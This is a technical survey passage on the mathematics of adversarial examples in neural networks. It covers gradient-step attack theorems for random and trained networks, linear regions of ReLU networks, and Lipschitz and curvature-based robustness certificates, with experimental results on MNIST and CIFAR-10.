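Bubeck and colleagues also cover ReLU networks with widths from roughly d·log²d up to exp(d^0.24). Together with Daniely and Schacham's result for shrinking networks, this left widths close to d uncovered. They add that the attack on ReLU networks doesn't need the gradient at x. It can use the sum of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. This direction works for any given input with high probability, though the attacker must still choose whether to step forwards or backwards.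 This matches the observation that a single "universal" perturbation can fool a trained classifier on many pictures.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. The layers can widen and narrow in any order, as long as the smallest width is greater than a certain power of the logarithm of the largest. The proof again shows that the gradient changes little in a ball, but it must account for the small jumps that ReLU causes in the gradient.

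This width condition is mild as networks grow, but the actual widths it requires are enormous. The proof assumes a minimum width of (C·ℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With C = 1, one hidden layer and equal widths, every layer would need about 10^780 neurons. The exponent reflects the proof technique and probably has little to do with the width at which the phenomenon begins.

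Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and showed that exponentially wide networks are no safer than merely wide ones. The limit mattered because the earlier theorems had left that question open, and because infinitely wide random networks have a well-understood description as Gaussian processes. For fully connected networks of fixed depth, the only width condition is that every layer's width tends to infinity, no matter how fast. The activation has to be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. This includes tanh, ReLU and much rougher functions.

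They do this by proving less about the gradient. The three checks require stability in the whole ball, but the derivation of −a/3 uses only the gradient's component along u, at points between x and x + u. So it is enough for f to be nearly linear along that line. The difficulty is that the line depends on the weights, so the weights no longer look random to the attacker.

Montanari and Wu's solution is easiest to see with one hidden layer. The slopes σ′(Wx) depend on W only through the pre-activations Wx. The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of Wx, so it is still random once Wx is known. Similar steps separate the information that the attack direction carries about the weights from what remains random, and the output at x + u can then be calculated from a few averages over neurons. For the most general activations, the theorem guarantees only that the probability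 of success tends to 1, without a rate. The paper gives an explicit rate for one hidden layer if σ is Lipschitz.

These results depend on the length of the input unless σ is ReLU or another function that scales with its argument. Montanari and Wu give the example σ(z) = max(0, z − 1). If ‖x‖ is much smaller than √d, nearly all pre-activations are far below 1, so the hidden neurons output zero and small changes to the input have no effect.

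### Convolutional networks

Convolutional layers reuse their weights at every position, which makes different parts of the network depend on each other, so the proofs for fully connected networks do not apply directly.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses rotations of the input instead of the gradient. It applies the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position. If the first layer's weights have no preferred direction, a rotated network is exactly as likely as the original, so a random network at a fixed input behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated input. If the fixed network's output is positive on a sizable fraction of the rotated inputs and negative on another sizable fraction, an isoperimetric inequality for rotations shows that almost all rotated inputs are close to both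 groups. The original input therefore very probably has a nearby input where the random network's output has the opposite sign.

The last step is to show that the network takes both signs often enough. If the activation is odd, like tanh, and the network has no offsets, then f(−x) = −f(x), so the two signs cover equal shares of the inputs. The theorem then holds at any depth and for any layers after the first. For ReLU, Daniely proves that each sign covers at least a 1/log d share of the inputs, where d is the number of input channels. This part of the proof requires fixed depth.

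The method gives no procedure for finding the adversarial example, and the distance it guarantees depends mainly on the number of channels, d, not on the total size of the picture. In the worst case, this distance is of order ‖x‖/√d. For typical inputs with no more positions than channels, it improves to the best possible order, ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of input values. For a colour photograph, which has three channels, the guaranteed distance is larger than ‖x‖.

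Daniely and Mehalel use the gradient again, which again gives an attack. For an input whose entries lie between −1 and 1, they prove that one gradient step of bounded length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are not close to zero, the input's length is of order √N, where N is the total number of input values, so the step is of the optimal order ‖x‖/√N. Each of the three checks has its own conditions.

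The proof that the output is small assumes that σ(0) = 0 and that σ′ is bounded. With t convolutional layers, the average squared output is then at most max|σ′|^(2t). A random quantity whose average square is q² exceeds 10q in absolute value with probability at most 1/100, so the output's absolute value is at most a = 10·max|σ′|^t with probability at least 99%.

For the large gradient, they assume that

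σ′(z)² + σ′(−z)² ≥ 2c²

for some c > 0 and every z. A random weight vector is as likely as its negative, so each pre-activation z is as likely as −z. The condition ensures that at least one of the two has a slope of size c or more, so each neuron has at least an even chance of passing on a fair part of the signal. For SiLU, GELU and softplus, the slopes at z and −z add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/2 and the condition holds. Softplus also has to be shifted down by log 2 to satisfy σ(0) = 0. The condition excludes tanh, because its slope tends to zero on both sides.

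The proof that the gradient is stable uses the layer-by-layer bound, which needs σ″ to be continuous and bounded and therefore excludes ReLU. This bound also needs each layer's spectral norm to be at most 30. That limit comes from a theorem that all singular values of a random convolutional layer, the factors by which its matrix stretches its principal directions, lie between 0.05 and 30. For a large enough image, the gradient change falls below C/3. The number of layers has to stay fixed, because the constants in all three checks are raised to powers that grow with depth.

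### How large the constants are

The published singular-value theorem requires each layer to have at least 20,000 times as many channels as the next, and the number of channels in every layer to be at least 400 million times the logarithm of the number of positions. Both requirements come from the lower bound of 0.05, which the main theorem doesn't use. The upper bound of 30 only requires a layer to have at least half as many input channels as output channels. Daniely and Mehalel include the lower bound because it completes the theorem and allows a simpler proof for activations whose slope never comes close to zero.

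Even without the ratio of 20,000, the theorem does not apply to ordinary image classifiers. The large-gradient check succeeds with a probability that depends on the number of output channels. For one layer and a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the term that depends on the channels falls below 1% only when there are about 3,200 output channels. The input would then need at least 1,600 channels, but a colour photograph has three.

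The guaranteed step is also very long. For one layer of shifted softplus, a is 10 and the lower bound on the gradient's length is about 0.00068, so the radius 2a/C is about 29,500. This is 1% of the input's length only if the input has about 9 trillion entries. The typical gradient of such a network is about 0.54, roughly 800 times the lower bound, and the typical output is about 0.5, so an actual attack would need a step of about 1. The theorem establishes how the distance scales with the size of the input, but typical values give a far better estimate of the distance itself.

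### Very deep networks

All the attack guarantees above assume fixed depth, and some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network can become nearly constant if it is deep enough. Their result requires at least d³ hidden layers of equal width, with the width in a broad range that depends on the depth. With probability at least 0.9, the network's outputs at any two inputs of length 1 differ by no more than a fraction of order √(log d/d).

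The cause is that a wide random ReLU layer moves any two inputs closer together in direction. If the angle between them is θ before the layer, the cosine of the angle afterwards is about

sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

Two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction and the last layer gives them almost the same output. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without offsets by k > 0 multiplies its output by k, so at this depth the output has the same sign for all nonzero inputs and no adversarial example exists at any distance.

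Such a network is useless as a classifier, and Montanari and Wu attribute its immunity to this lack of balance. By the isoperimetric argument, a deep network that takes both signs on a fair share of inputs must have a sign flip close to most inputs. It is unclear whether one gradient step would find these flips. Montanari and Wu expect random functions to become rougher as depth increases, and the gradient at x predicts nearby values less accurately when the function is rougher. Daniely's theorem for odd activations covers networks of this kind at any depth, but it only shows that the flip exists.

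### Trained networks

These proofs rely on independence that training removes. At the start, the output weights are random and independent of the hidden layers, which keeps the output and the entries of the backpropagated gradient small. Training adjusts all the weights to the same data and pushes the scores of training examples away from zero, so the output may be much larger and the gradient may be less stable. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear, and the convolutional theorems of 2025 and 2026 also cover only random weights.

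One exception is lazy training, a regime in which a very wide network learns its task while each neuron's weights barely move from their random starting values. The trained network keeps many properties of the random one. *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah, Mianjy and Arora, 2022) proves that a single gradient step still finds adversarial examples for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in this regime. The proof extends Bubeck and colleagues' proof, so it uses gradient stability. It doesn't apply to networks whose weights move substantially during training.

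In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) also study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but let the weights move freely. As Montanari and Wu summarise the result, the trained network is not robust if it classifies the whole training set correctly and the number of training examples is at most about √d. The proof relies on the tendency of gradient-based training to move such networks towards solutions that satisfy the optimality conditions for a large margin, rather than on gradient stability. At such a solution, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so a small step along a suitable combination of training inputs affects many neurons, and their contributions add up. Training selects a non-robust solution even on data sets for which a robust network exists.

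Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) consider data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, again with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each training update changes a neuron's weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The trained network can therefore have a large gradient in directions perpendicular to the subspace, and small steps in those directions can flip its decision.

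For deeper trained networks, the evidence is experimental. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled each image x to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1, and attacked 1,000 images with gradient descent. For most images, the attack flipped the sign of the output within a distance of a few units. This is not far from the distance the theorems predict for random networks. However, gradient descent takes many steps and corrects its direction at each one, so its success does not show that the gradient was stable.

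## ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps

The layer-by-layer bound on the gradient change fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 for negative pre-activations to 1 for positive ones. As long as no pre-activation changes sign, every slope stays fixed and the gradient is constant. The inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive neurons form a linear region. The gradient jumps at the border of a region, where some neuron's pre-activation is zero.

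In a network with one hidden layer, crossing the border of neuron i adds the vector uᵢwᵢ to the gradient or removes it. The jump has length |uᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖ no matter how short the step across the border is, so there is no finite curvature constant β.

In a wide network, though, each jump is small. In a ReLU network with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden neurons and the same random weights as the earlier tanh network, a typical jump has length 0.01, while the gradient has length 0.71. How much the gradient changes therefore depends on how many neurons flip, meaning that their pre-activations change sign.

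### A step in a fixed direction

This calculation is for random weights and a direction chosen without looking at them. Let x have length √d, and let x′ be the point reached by a step of length r perpendicular to x. The border of neuron i is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to wᵢ. Because wᵢ points in a random direction, the chance that this hyperplane separates x from x′ is the angle between them divided by π. For a short step the angle is about r/√d, so

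share of neurons that flip ≈ r/(π√d).

Each flipped neuron changes the gradient by a vector of squared length about 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. The output weights have random signs, so these vectors point in unrelated directions and their squared lengths add up to about r/(π√d). The gradient itself is a sum over the active half of the neurons, so its squared length is about 1/2. Hence

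relative gradient change ≈ √(2r/(π√d)).

For d = 10,000 and r = 1, about 32 of the 10,000 neurons flip and the gradient changes by 8%. Bubeck and colleagues use a simpler upper bound on the chance of a flip in their proof for ReLU, which is 4.3% here instead of 0.32%.

The gradient change grows with the square root of r, because the number of flipped neurons is proportional to r but their contributions partly cancel. Shortening the step therefore reduces the change less than it does for a smooth activation. At r = 1, the gradient changes by about 8% in the ReLU network and 0.8% in the tanh network. At r = 0.1, it changes by 2.5% in the ReLU network and 0.08% in the tanh network.

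A step against the gradient, as in the one-step attack, does depend on the weights. A similar calculation for r = 1 gives a change of about 11%. This network's typical output is also about 0.71, so a step of about 1 should still flip its sign.

### The worst step in the ball

An attacker who knows the weights can flip far more than 32 neurons by targeting those with pre-activations closest to zero. In the example, the 565 closest are all within about 0.07 of zero, and together they form a vector of length 0.97. Their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a step of length 1 can bring all 565 pre-activations to zero, and moving slightly further flips the neurons. This changes the gradient by about 0.24, a third of its length.

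There is also a limit on how many neurons any step can flip. Bartlett and colleagues obtain one by choosing a threshold τ. A neuron that flips either had a pre-activation of size at most τ at x, or its pre-activation moved by more than τ. Each neuron of the latter kind adds at least τ² to the squared length of the total movement, so

number of flips ≤ (number of i with |zᵢ| ≤ τ) + ‖z′ − z‖²/τ²,

where z and z′ are the pre-activations at x and x′. The first count involves only x, which the attacker did not choose. The second term is at most ‖W‖²r²/τ² for every point in the ball, so the bound covers the worst case. In the example, τ = 0.1 and r = 1 give about 800 + 400 = 1,200 flips. The true maximum therefore lies somewhere between 565 and 1,200.

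When m = d, both figures grow like (rm)^(2/3), so the share of neurons that can flip shrinks as the network widens, but only in proportion to m^(-1/3), which is too slow to give a useful bound at ordinary sizes. If the 1,200 flipped neurons were those with the largest output weights, multiplying by the spectral norm would give a bound of 1.4 on the gradient change, twice the gradient's length. This bound falls below half the gradient's length only at around 700 million neurons.

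### A bound with two parts

Bartlett and colleagues point out that the proof of a nearby sign flip does not need the gradient change to be proportional to distance. It is enough that

‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε + φ(‖v‖),

where φ is an increasing function and the right-hand side is much smaller than the gradient's length. The constant ε makes room for the jumps, and it decreases as the network widens.

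For one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues prove an explicit bound of this kind. Without its constants and logarithms, it is

(r/√d)^(1/4) + √(d/m),

for r between 1 and √d/2. The second part plays the role of ε. It arises because the proof checks a grid of points in the ball and then has to cover the gaps between them. With a smooth activation, β limits what can happen in a gap. For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues instead count the neurons that can flip inside one very small cell of the grid, and show that there are at most 4d of them. Together these neurons can change the gradient by an amount of order √(d/m), up to a logarithm.

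The number of flipped neurons can be of order d because, in d dimensions, the borders of d neurons usually meet at a point, and an arbitrarily short step near that point can flip all of them. These flips have little effect only if the flipped neurons are a small fraction of the layer, which is why the theorem requires more neurons than the input has entries. With the published constants, the bound falls below the gradient's length only for inputs with more than 10²⁰ entries.

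### One term per layer

For deeper networks, Bartlett and colleagues split the gradient difference into one term per hidden layer. In the notation of the smooth case, D_ℓ is the diagonal matrix of slopes in layer ℓ, p_(ℓ+1) is the gradient at x with respect to that layer's outputs, and a prime marks quantities at x′. Then

∇f(x′) − ∇f(x) = Σ_ℓ W₁ᵀD′₁ ⋯ W_(ℓ−1)ᵀD′_(ℓ−1) · W_ℓᵀ(D′_ℓ − D_ℓ) p_(ℓ+1).

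This follows from writing out the recursion for smooth activations in full. It switches the slopes from their values at x to their values at x′ one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer. For ReLU, D′_ℓ − D_ℓ has an entry of 1 or −1 for each neuron that flips and zeros elsewhere, so each term picks out the flipped neurons of one layer.

Bounding a term means controlling three things:

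- The gradient p_(ℓ+1) depends only on x. Bartlett and colleagues prove that it has the same distribution as if a fair coin decided whether each later neuron is active. It therefore points in a uniformly random direction, and a small share of neurons carries only a small part of its length.
- The threshold argument limits the number of flips in layer ℓ, given how far the layer's pre-activations can move.
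- The product of the earlier layers depends on x′, so its bound has to hold for every point the attacker might choose.

The decomposition also gives an estimate for a direction fixed in advance. A wide random ReLU layer hardly changes a small angle between two inputs, so about the same share of neurons flips in each layer. The terms of the decomposition are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths roughly add. With t hidden layers of equal width, the relative change in the gradient is therefore about √t times the value for one layer, or 18% for five layers in the example, whereas the worst-case bounds grow exponentially with depth.

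### Why the narrowest earlier layer matters

The proof again uses a grid to cover all of the attacker's choices, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the set being covered. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs, 100 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10,000 in its second. The first layer maps the ball into a space of 100 dimensions, so a 100-dimensional grid is enough for the layers after it. The number of points in this grid is only about the hundredth root of the number in a grid over the inputs.

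This saving is essential because the chance that an estimate fails for a random layer falls exponentially with that layer's width. For a layer of 100 neurons, the chance is small enough to show that the estimate probably holds at every point of a grid in 100 dimensions, but not in 10,000 dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues therefore start a new grid whenever the width falls to a new minimum.

The narrow layer also limits the size of the ball. The input has length 100, but the outputs of 100 neurons have a length of order 10. A step in the worst direction keeps almost all of its length through the first layer, so it is about ten times larger relative to the layer's outputs than relative to the input. The proof therefore uses a radius equal to the square root of the smallest width, divided by a large power of a logarithm.

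If layer ℓ is not much wider than the narrowest layer before it, the limit on the number of flips is enough to bound its term, as in Daniely and Schacham's proof for shrinking networks. If it is much wider, the layers in between can stretch vectors so much that this limit is too weak alone, so the proof also uses the cancellation between neurons with random signs, as Bubeck and colleagues do for one hidden layer. The final bound on the gradient change is C^t/(log d_max)^t, where d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, increasing the width from a million neurons to a trillion only halves the bound.

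Experiments suggest that the gradient predicts sign flips at far smaller widths. Bubeck and colleagues tried single gradient steps on random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and neurons, a single step flipped the output's sign for all 10,000 samples. At 50 inputs this is weak evidence, because the search allowed steps longer than the input. The shortest successful step is better evidence, because its length stayed roughly constant as the number of inputs grew, so it shrank relative to the input.

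### A ball with a provably constant gradient

For a trained ReLU network, one can compute a ball in which the gradient does not change at all. Lee and colleagues use the fact that inside a linear region, the pre-activation of every neuron, even in a deep layer, is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Its distance to zero is therefore its size divided by the length of its gradient, just as for a linear score. The radius of the ball is the smallest of these distances:

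radius = min over all hidden neurons i of |zᵢ(x)|/‖∇zᵢ(x)‖.

The linear formula for a deep neuron may be wrong outside the region, but this doesn't matter because no slope changes before the input reaches the nearest border. The gradient can be constant over a set larger than the region, since neighbouring regions sometimes have the same gradient. Lee and colleagues note that Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein found a version of the formula for other norms at the same time, and used it to train small networks against adversarial examples.

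The formula uses the gradient of every hidden neuron, and computing each one with a separate backward pass would be slow. Lee and colleagues instead freeze each ReLU's slope at its value for x, which makes the network linear. They feed it a zero vector and, for each input coordinate, a vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the zero vector's results from those for each other vector gives every neuron's derivative with respect to that coordinate. For d inputs this takes d + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel.

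To enlarge the ball, one could reward its radius directly during training. But the minimum involves only one neuron at a time, and dividing by a gradient length makes the objective hard to optimise. Lee and colleagues replace it with a penalty for each neuron,

‖∇zᵢ‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|),

where C sets the balance between the two parts. The first part shortens the neuron's gradient and the second pushes its pre-activation at least 1 away from zero. Both increase the distance to the border. The penalty resembles the objective of a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary far from the data, but it needs no labels. The full method, called ROLL (robust local linearity), adds it up over all neurons or over those with the largest penalties.

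They tested it with a fully connected network on MNIST and with a recurrent network that identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| MNIST | ROLL | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| MNIST | ROLL, stronger penalty | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.435 |
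| Vowels | ordinary | 98% | 0.00006 | 0.0004 |
| Vowels | ROLL | 98% | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| Vowels | ROLL, other settings | 97% | 0.0012 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, the median radius grew 15-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. The radii are still small. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so even a radius of 0.03 is about a third of a percent of that length. The vowel results are less reliable because Lee and colleagues chose the settings using the test set.

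With ordinary training, all 10,000 MNIST test images lay in different linear regions. With the stronger penalty, they lay in 8,523 regions, some of which contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. The network still tells such a pair apart, using a single linear function.

Penalising all neurons at every training step on MNIST took about 0.027 seconds with the forward-pass method and 0.31 seconds with backpropagation. Estimating the penalty from three randomly chosen input coordinates reduced this to 0.003 seconds, a little over twice the time of ordinary training.

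Computing the radius required too much computation for colour photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the Caltech-256 collection with the sampled penalty and searched for large gradient changes with a genetic algorithm, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/256. Among the largest changes found, ROLL lowered the median by only 6% but the maximum by 29%. These figures don't bound the gradient change, because a better search might find larger changes.

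### Why the constant region is so small

A ball with a constant gradient can't cross any border, so the nearest border limits its radius. In the random network with 10,000 inputs and neurons, each border lies at a distance of about |zᵢ|, and the nearest is typically about 0.0001 away, which sets the certified radius. Yet crossing that border changes the gradient by only about 1.4% of its length. A step in a fixed direction usually covers about 0.03 before it meets any border, and after a distance of 1, ten thousand times the certified radius, the gradient has changed by only 8%.

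Widening the network makes this gap larger. A network with a million neurons has a hundred times as many borders, so with the same 10,000 inputs the nearest border is typically 0.000001 away. The jump at each border is ten times smaller, and the gradient still changes by 8% over a step of length 1. The certified radius has shrunk a hundredfold, even though the gradient is just as stable over that step.

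In trained networks these ratios can be quite different, because training may produce a few neurons with large jumps close to the data. The radius depends on where the borders are, not on how much the gradient changes there. A neuron whose output weight is almost zero can therefore limit the certified ball as much as any other, even if its flip would barely affect the gradient of the score.

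## Certifying that no adversarial example is near

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the gradient is constant, so the score equals its tangent approximation. A smooth network usually has no such region, but a bound on the curvature constant β limits how far the score can fall below the tangent. This limit is enough to compute a certified radius, a distance within which there is provably no adversarial example.

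In this section, m is the margin f(x) of a correctly classified input, so it is positive, and g is the length of the gradient at x.

### The Lipschitz certificate

If f has Lipschitz constant L, a step of length s lowers the score by at most Ls. The score therefore stays positive at every distance below

m/L.

This radius doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Many methods instead bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of class scores. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as that vector, so *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the radius as m/(√2·L), where L is the vector's constant.

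Once L is known, computing the certificate takes a single forward pass, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out. Nearly every feed-forward network has a finite L, with attention layers as the main exception. The difficulty is finding a bound on L small enough, compared with the margins, to give a useful radius.

### The curvature certificate

The Lipschitz certificate assumes that the score falls at the maximum rate L from the start. But we can compute the gradient at x, and it may be much shorter than L. For a step u of length s, the quadratic bound on the tangent's error gives

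f(x + u) ≥ m + ∇f(x)·u − βs²/2 ≥ m − gs − βs²/2.

The right-hand side falls as s grows and reaches zero at

(−g + √(g² + 2βm))/β.

No step shorter than this radius can flip the sign. The radius can also be written as 2m/(g + √(g² + 2βm)), which still works when β is zero. It then equals m/g, the exact flip distance of a linear function. When g is zero, the radius is √(2m/β), which is exact for the parabola 1 − 50x².

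### The attack certificate

The quadratic bound also limits how far the score can rise above the tangent. After a step of length s straight against the gradient,

f(x + u) ≤ m − gs + βs²/2.

The right-hand side has its minimum, m − g²/(2β), at s = g/β. It therefore reaches zero only if g² ≥ 2βm, and it does so at

(g − √(g² − 2βm))/β.

Evaluating the network only at x is enough to show that a sign flip exists at about this distance or closer. This is the one-step argument for random networks, using the actual margin and gradient instead of bounds that hold with high probability. If g² < 2βm, a flip may still be nearby, but we can't prove it with this bound.

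Entesari and colleagues derive both formulas, along with versions for other norms. The tangent estimate of the distance, m/g, always lies between the two radii, and both radii approach it as β shrinks.

### An example

Let m = 1, g = 2, β = 1.5 and L = 3.

- The Lipschitz certificate is 1/3, or about 0.33.
- The curvature certificate is (−2 + √7)/1.5, or about 0.43.
- The attack certificate is (2 − √1)/1.5, or about 0.67.

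The nearest adversarial example therefore lies between 0.43 and 0.67 from x. The tangent predicts 0.5.

The tanh network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons has a much narrower range. Its typical margin is 0.63, its gradient has length 0.68 and its curvature constant is about 0.04. These values give a range from 0.90 (the curvature certificate) to 0.95 (the attack certificate), whereas the Lipschitz bound of 2 certifies only 0.31. With the looser curvature bound of 0.12, the range is still only 0.86 to 1.02.

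### When curvature beats the Lipschitz constant

The curvature certificate is at least as large as m/L if the quadratic lower bound on the score is still non-negative at distance m/L. Substituting s = m/L and rearranging gives the condition

β ≤ 2L(L − g)/m.

In the example, the right-hand side is 6, so the curvature certificate would be better for any β below 6. The attack certificate requires a smaller β, at most g²/(2m) = 2.

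The condition is easiest to satisfy when the margin is small, because the score then has little distance over which to curve. It is hardest to satisfy when g is close to L, in which case m/L is already close to m/g and almost no improvement on m/L is possible.

Both certificates are valid, so one can always use the larger radius, or combine the two. At distance s from x, the gradient's length is at most g + βs and also at most L. Integrating the smaller of these bounds from x outward limits how far the score can fall. If g + βs reaches L before the score can reach zero, the combined radius is m/L + (L − g)²/(2βL). With β = 6 in the example, each certificate alone gives 0.33 and the combination gives 0.36.

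With more than two classes, the margin has a kink wherever the strongest rival class changes, so it has no finite β. The solution is to compute a separate radius for each rival, using the difference between the correct class's score and that rival's score. The certified radius is the smallest of these, while an attack certificate requires only one rival.

### Computing β for a trained network

A certificate needs an upper bound on β. The largest curvature found by sampling inputs is not enough, because the curvature could be greater at an input that was not sampled. A bound that is too large only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.

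Singla and Feizi bound the input Hessian with the weights' absolute values, as described earlier, and then find the radius by numerical optimisation instead of the closed formula. For a number η between 0 and 1/β, they minimise

½‖x′ − x‖² + η·f(x′)

over all x′. The squared distance curves upwards at rate 1 in every direction, and ηf curves downwards at a rate of at most ηβ, which is at most 1. The sum is therefore convex, so gradient descent can find its global minimum. At any point where f is zero, the expression equals half the squared distance to x. Its minimum is therefore a lower bound on half the squared flip distance, and the best certificate comes from the η that makes this minimum largest.

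If f is zero at the minimising point, that point is the nearest one on the decision boundary and the radius is exact. With the same β, the radius is never smaller than the closed formula's, because the optimisation uses the network's actual values at other inputs, not just its tangent at x. However, every input needs its own iterative search.

Entesari and colleagues treat the network as a chain of functions and apply their composition rule, β(F∘G) ≤ β(G)·L(F) + β(F)·L(G)², from the first layer to the last. To see where its two terms come from, note that the derivative of the composition is the derivative of F at G(x), multiplied by the derivative of G at x. Suppose the input moves by a distance s:

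- The derivative of G changes by at most β(G)·s, and multiplying by the derivative of F stretches this change by at most L(F).
- The output of G moves by at most L(G)·s, so the derivative of F changes by at most β(F)·L(G)·s. Multiplying by the derivative of G adds another factor of L(G).

At each layer, the algorithm needs two constants for the layer itself and the same two for everything before it. It handles convolutional layers directly, whereas Singla and Feizi's method would require writing them out as huge ordinary matrices. It also allows skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

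Because Lipschitz constants appear throughout the rule, Entesari and colleagues avoid simply multiplying the layers' spectral norms. They use LipLT, an earlier method that separates the linear part of each activation. If the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, then σ(z) equals z/2 plus a remainder whose slope lies between −1/2 and 1/2. For two weight matrices with σ between them, this gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖,

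which is never more than the product of the norms. For two large random square matrices with spectral norm 2, the bound is about 3.3 instead of 4.

The resulting β depends only on the weights, so it needs to be calculated only once for all inputs. Each input then needs a forward pass and one gradient for each rival class. Entesari and colleagues count the multiplications needed to calculate β but give no measured run times. Each term in the count is a product of layer widths, as in a forward pass, but the number of terms rises quickly with depth.

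### Bounds for one input or one region

The curvature constant compares the gradients at any two points, but the certificate only compares the gradient at x with gradients elsewhere. Entesari and colleagues therefore define an anchored constant, in which one of the two points is always x. The derivation of the certificate stays the same. For the function tanh itself, the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is less than 0.582, because every straight line from that point on the curve to another has a slope below 0.582.

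The composition rule has an anchored version:

β(F∘G, x) ≤ L(F)·β(G, x) + ‖DG(x)‖·β(F, G(x))·L(G, x).

The length of G's actual derivative at x, ‖DG(x)‖, replaces one factor of L(G). L(F) remains a global constant because the other point can be anywhere. In fully connected networks of various depths trained on MNIST, the anchored bounds on both L and β were much smaller on average than the global ones, but they have to be recomputed for every input.

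In *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) restrict both points to a chosen region around x. They find the range each pre-activation can cover when the input stays in that region, then use only the values σ′ and σ″ take over that range. For tanh, the largest absolute value of σ″ is 0.77 overall, but 0.20 for pre-activations between −0.1 and 0.1 and 0.02 for those above 3.

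Such a bound is valid only inside its region, so one has to choose a radius r before computing β for the ball of that radius. If gr + βr²/2 is less than m, the ball contains no adversarial example, and one can try a larger r.

For large regions, Sharifi and Fazlyab use branch and bound. They split the region into smaller pieces and bound the output on each piece, splitting again wherever the bound is too loose. They mainly aim to find all the outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs, which matters when the network controls a machine.

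### Results on images

Entesari and colleagues compared their compositional bound with Singla and Feizi's bound on a six-layer fully connected MNIST network. They used Singla and Feizi's numerical optimisation with both bounds, so only the value of β differed. The compositional bound gave larger certified radii.

They also tested certificates on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

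| Network | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, 0.7 million weights | ordinary training | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| same | CRM | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| same | curvature | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| 6 fully connected layers, 4 million weights | ordinary training | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
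| same | CRM | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| same | curvature | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz network, 1 million weights | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| same | SLL and curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The CRM method trains for large Lipschitz certificates, and SLL builds layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The curvature rows use networks trained with a penalty on the bound for β. Without a penalty or built-in constraint, the networks had no certified images.

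The table doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the certificate, but another comparison does so for the fully connected network. With the same trained weights, the curvature certificate was larger than the Lipschitz certificate for every test image. In the 1-Lipschitz network, adding the curvature penalty raised certified accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points at the smallest radius and 5.1 at the largest, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 points.

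For another fully connected network with an accuracy of 56.19%, Entesari and colleagues used both kinds of certificate at radius 0.14. The curvature certificate proved 47.16% of the test images safe. The attack certificate proved that another 6.45% could be attacked, so the true robust accuracy is between 47.16% and 49.74%. PGD reduced accuracy to 48.46%, which is a tighter upper limit. An adversarial example found by an attack already proves that the image can be attacked, so the main benefit of an attack certificate is avoiding that search for some images.

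Attack certificates were rarer in a 1-Lipschitz network. They covered about 150 of roughly 5,000 correctly classified images, and the attack radius was below 0.07 for all of those covered. The distances are short because the certificate requires g² ≥ 2βm. For a given gradient g and curvature β, only images with a small margin m meet this condition, and those images are already close to the decision boundary.

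### Using the change in the Hessian

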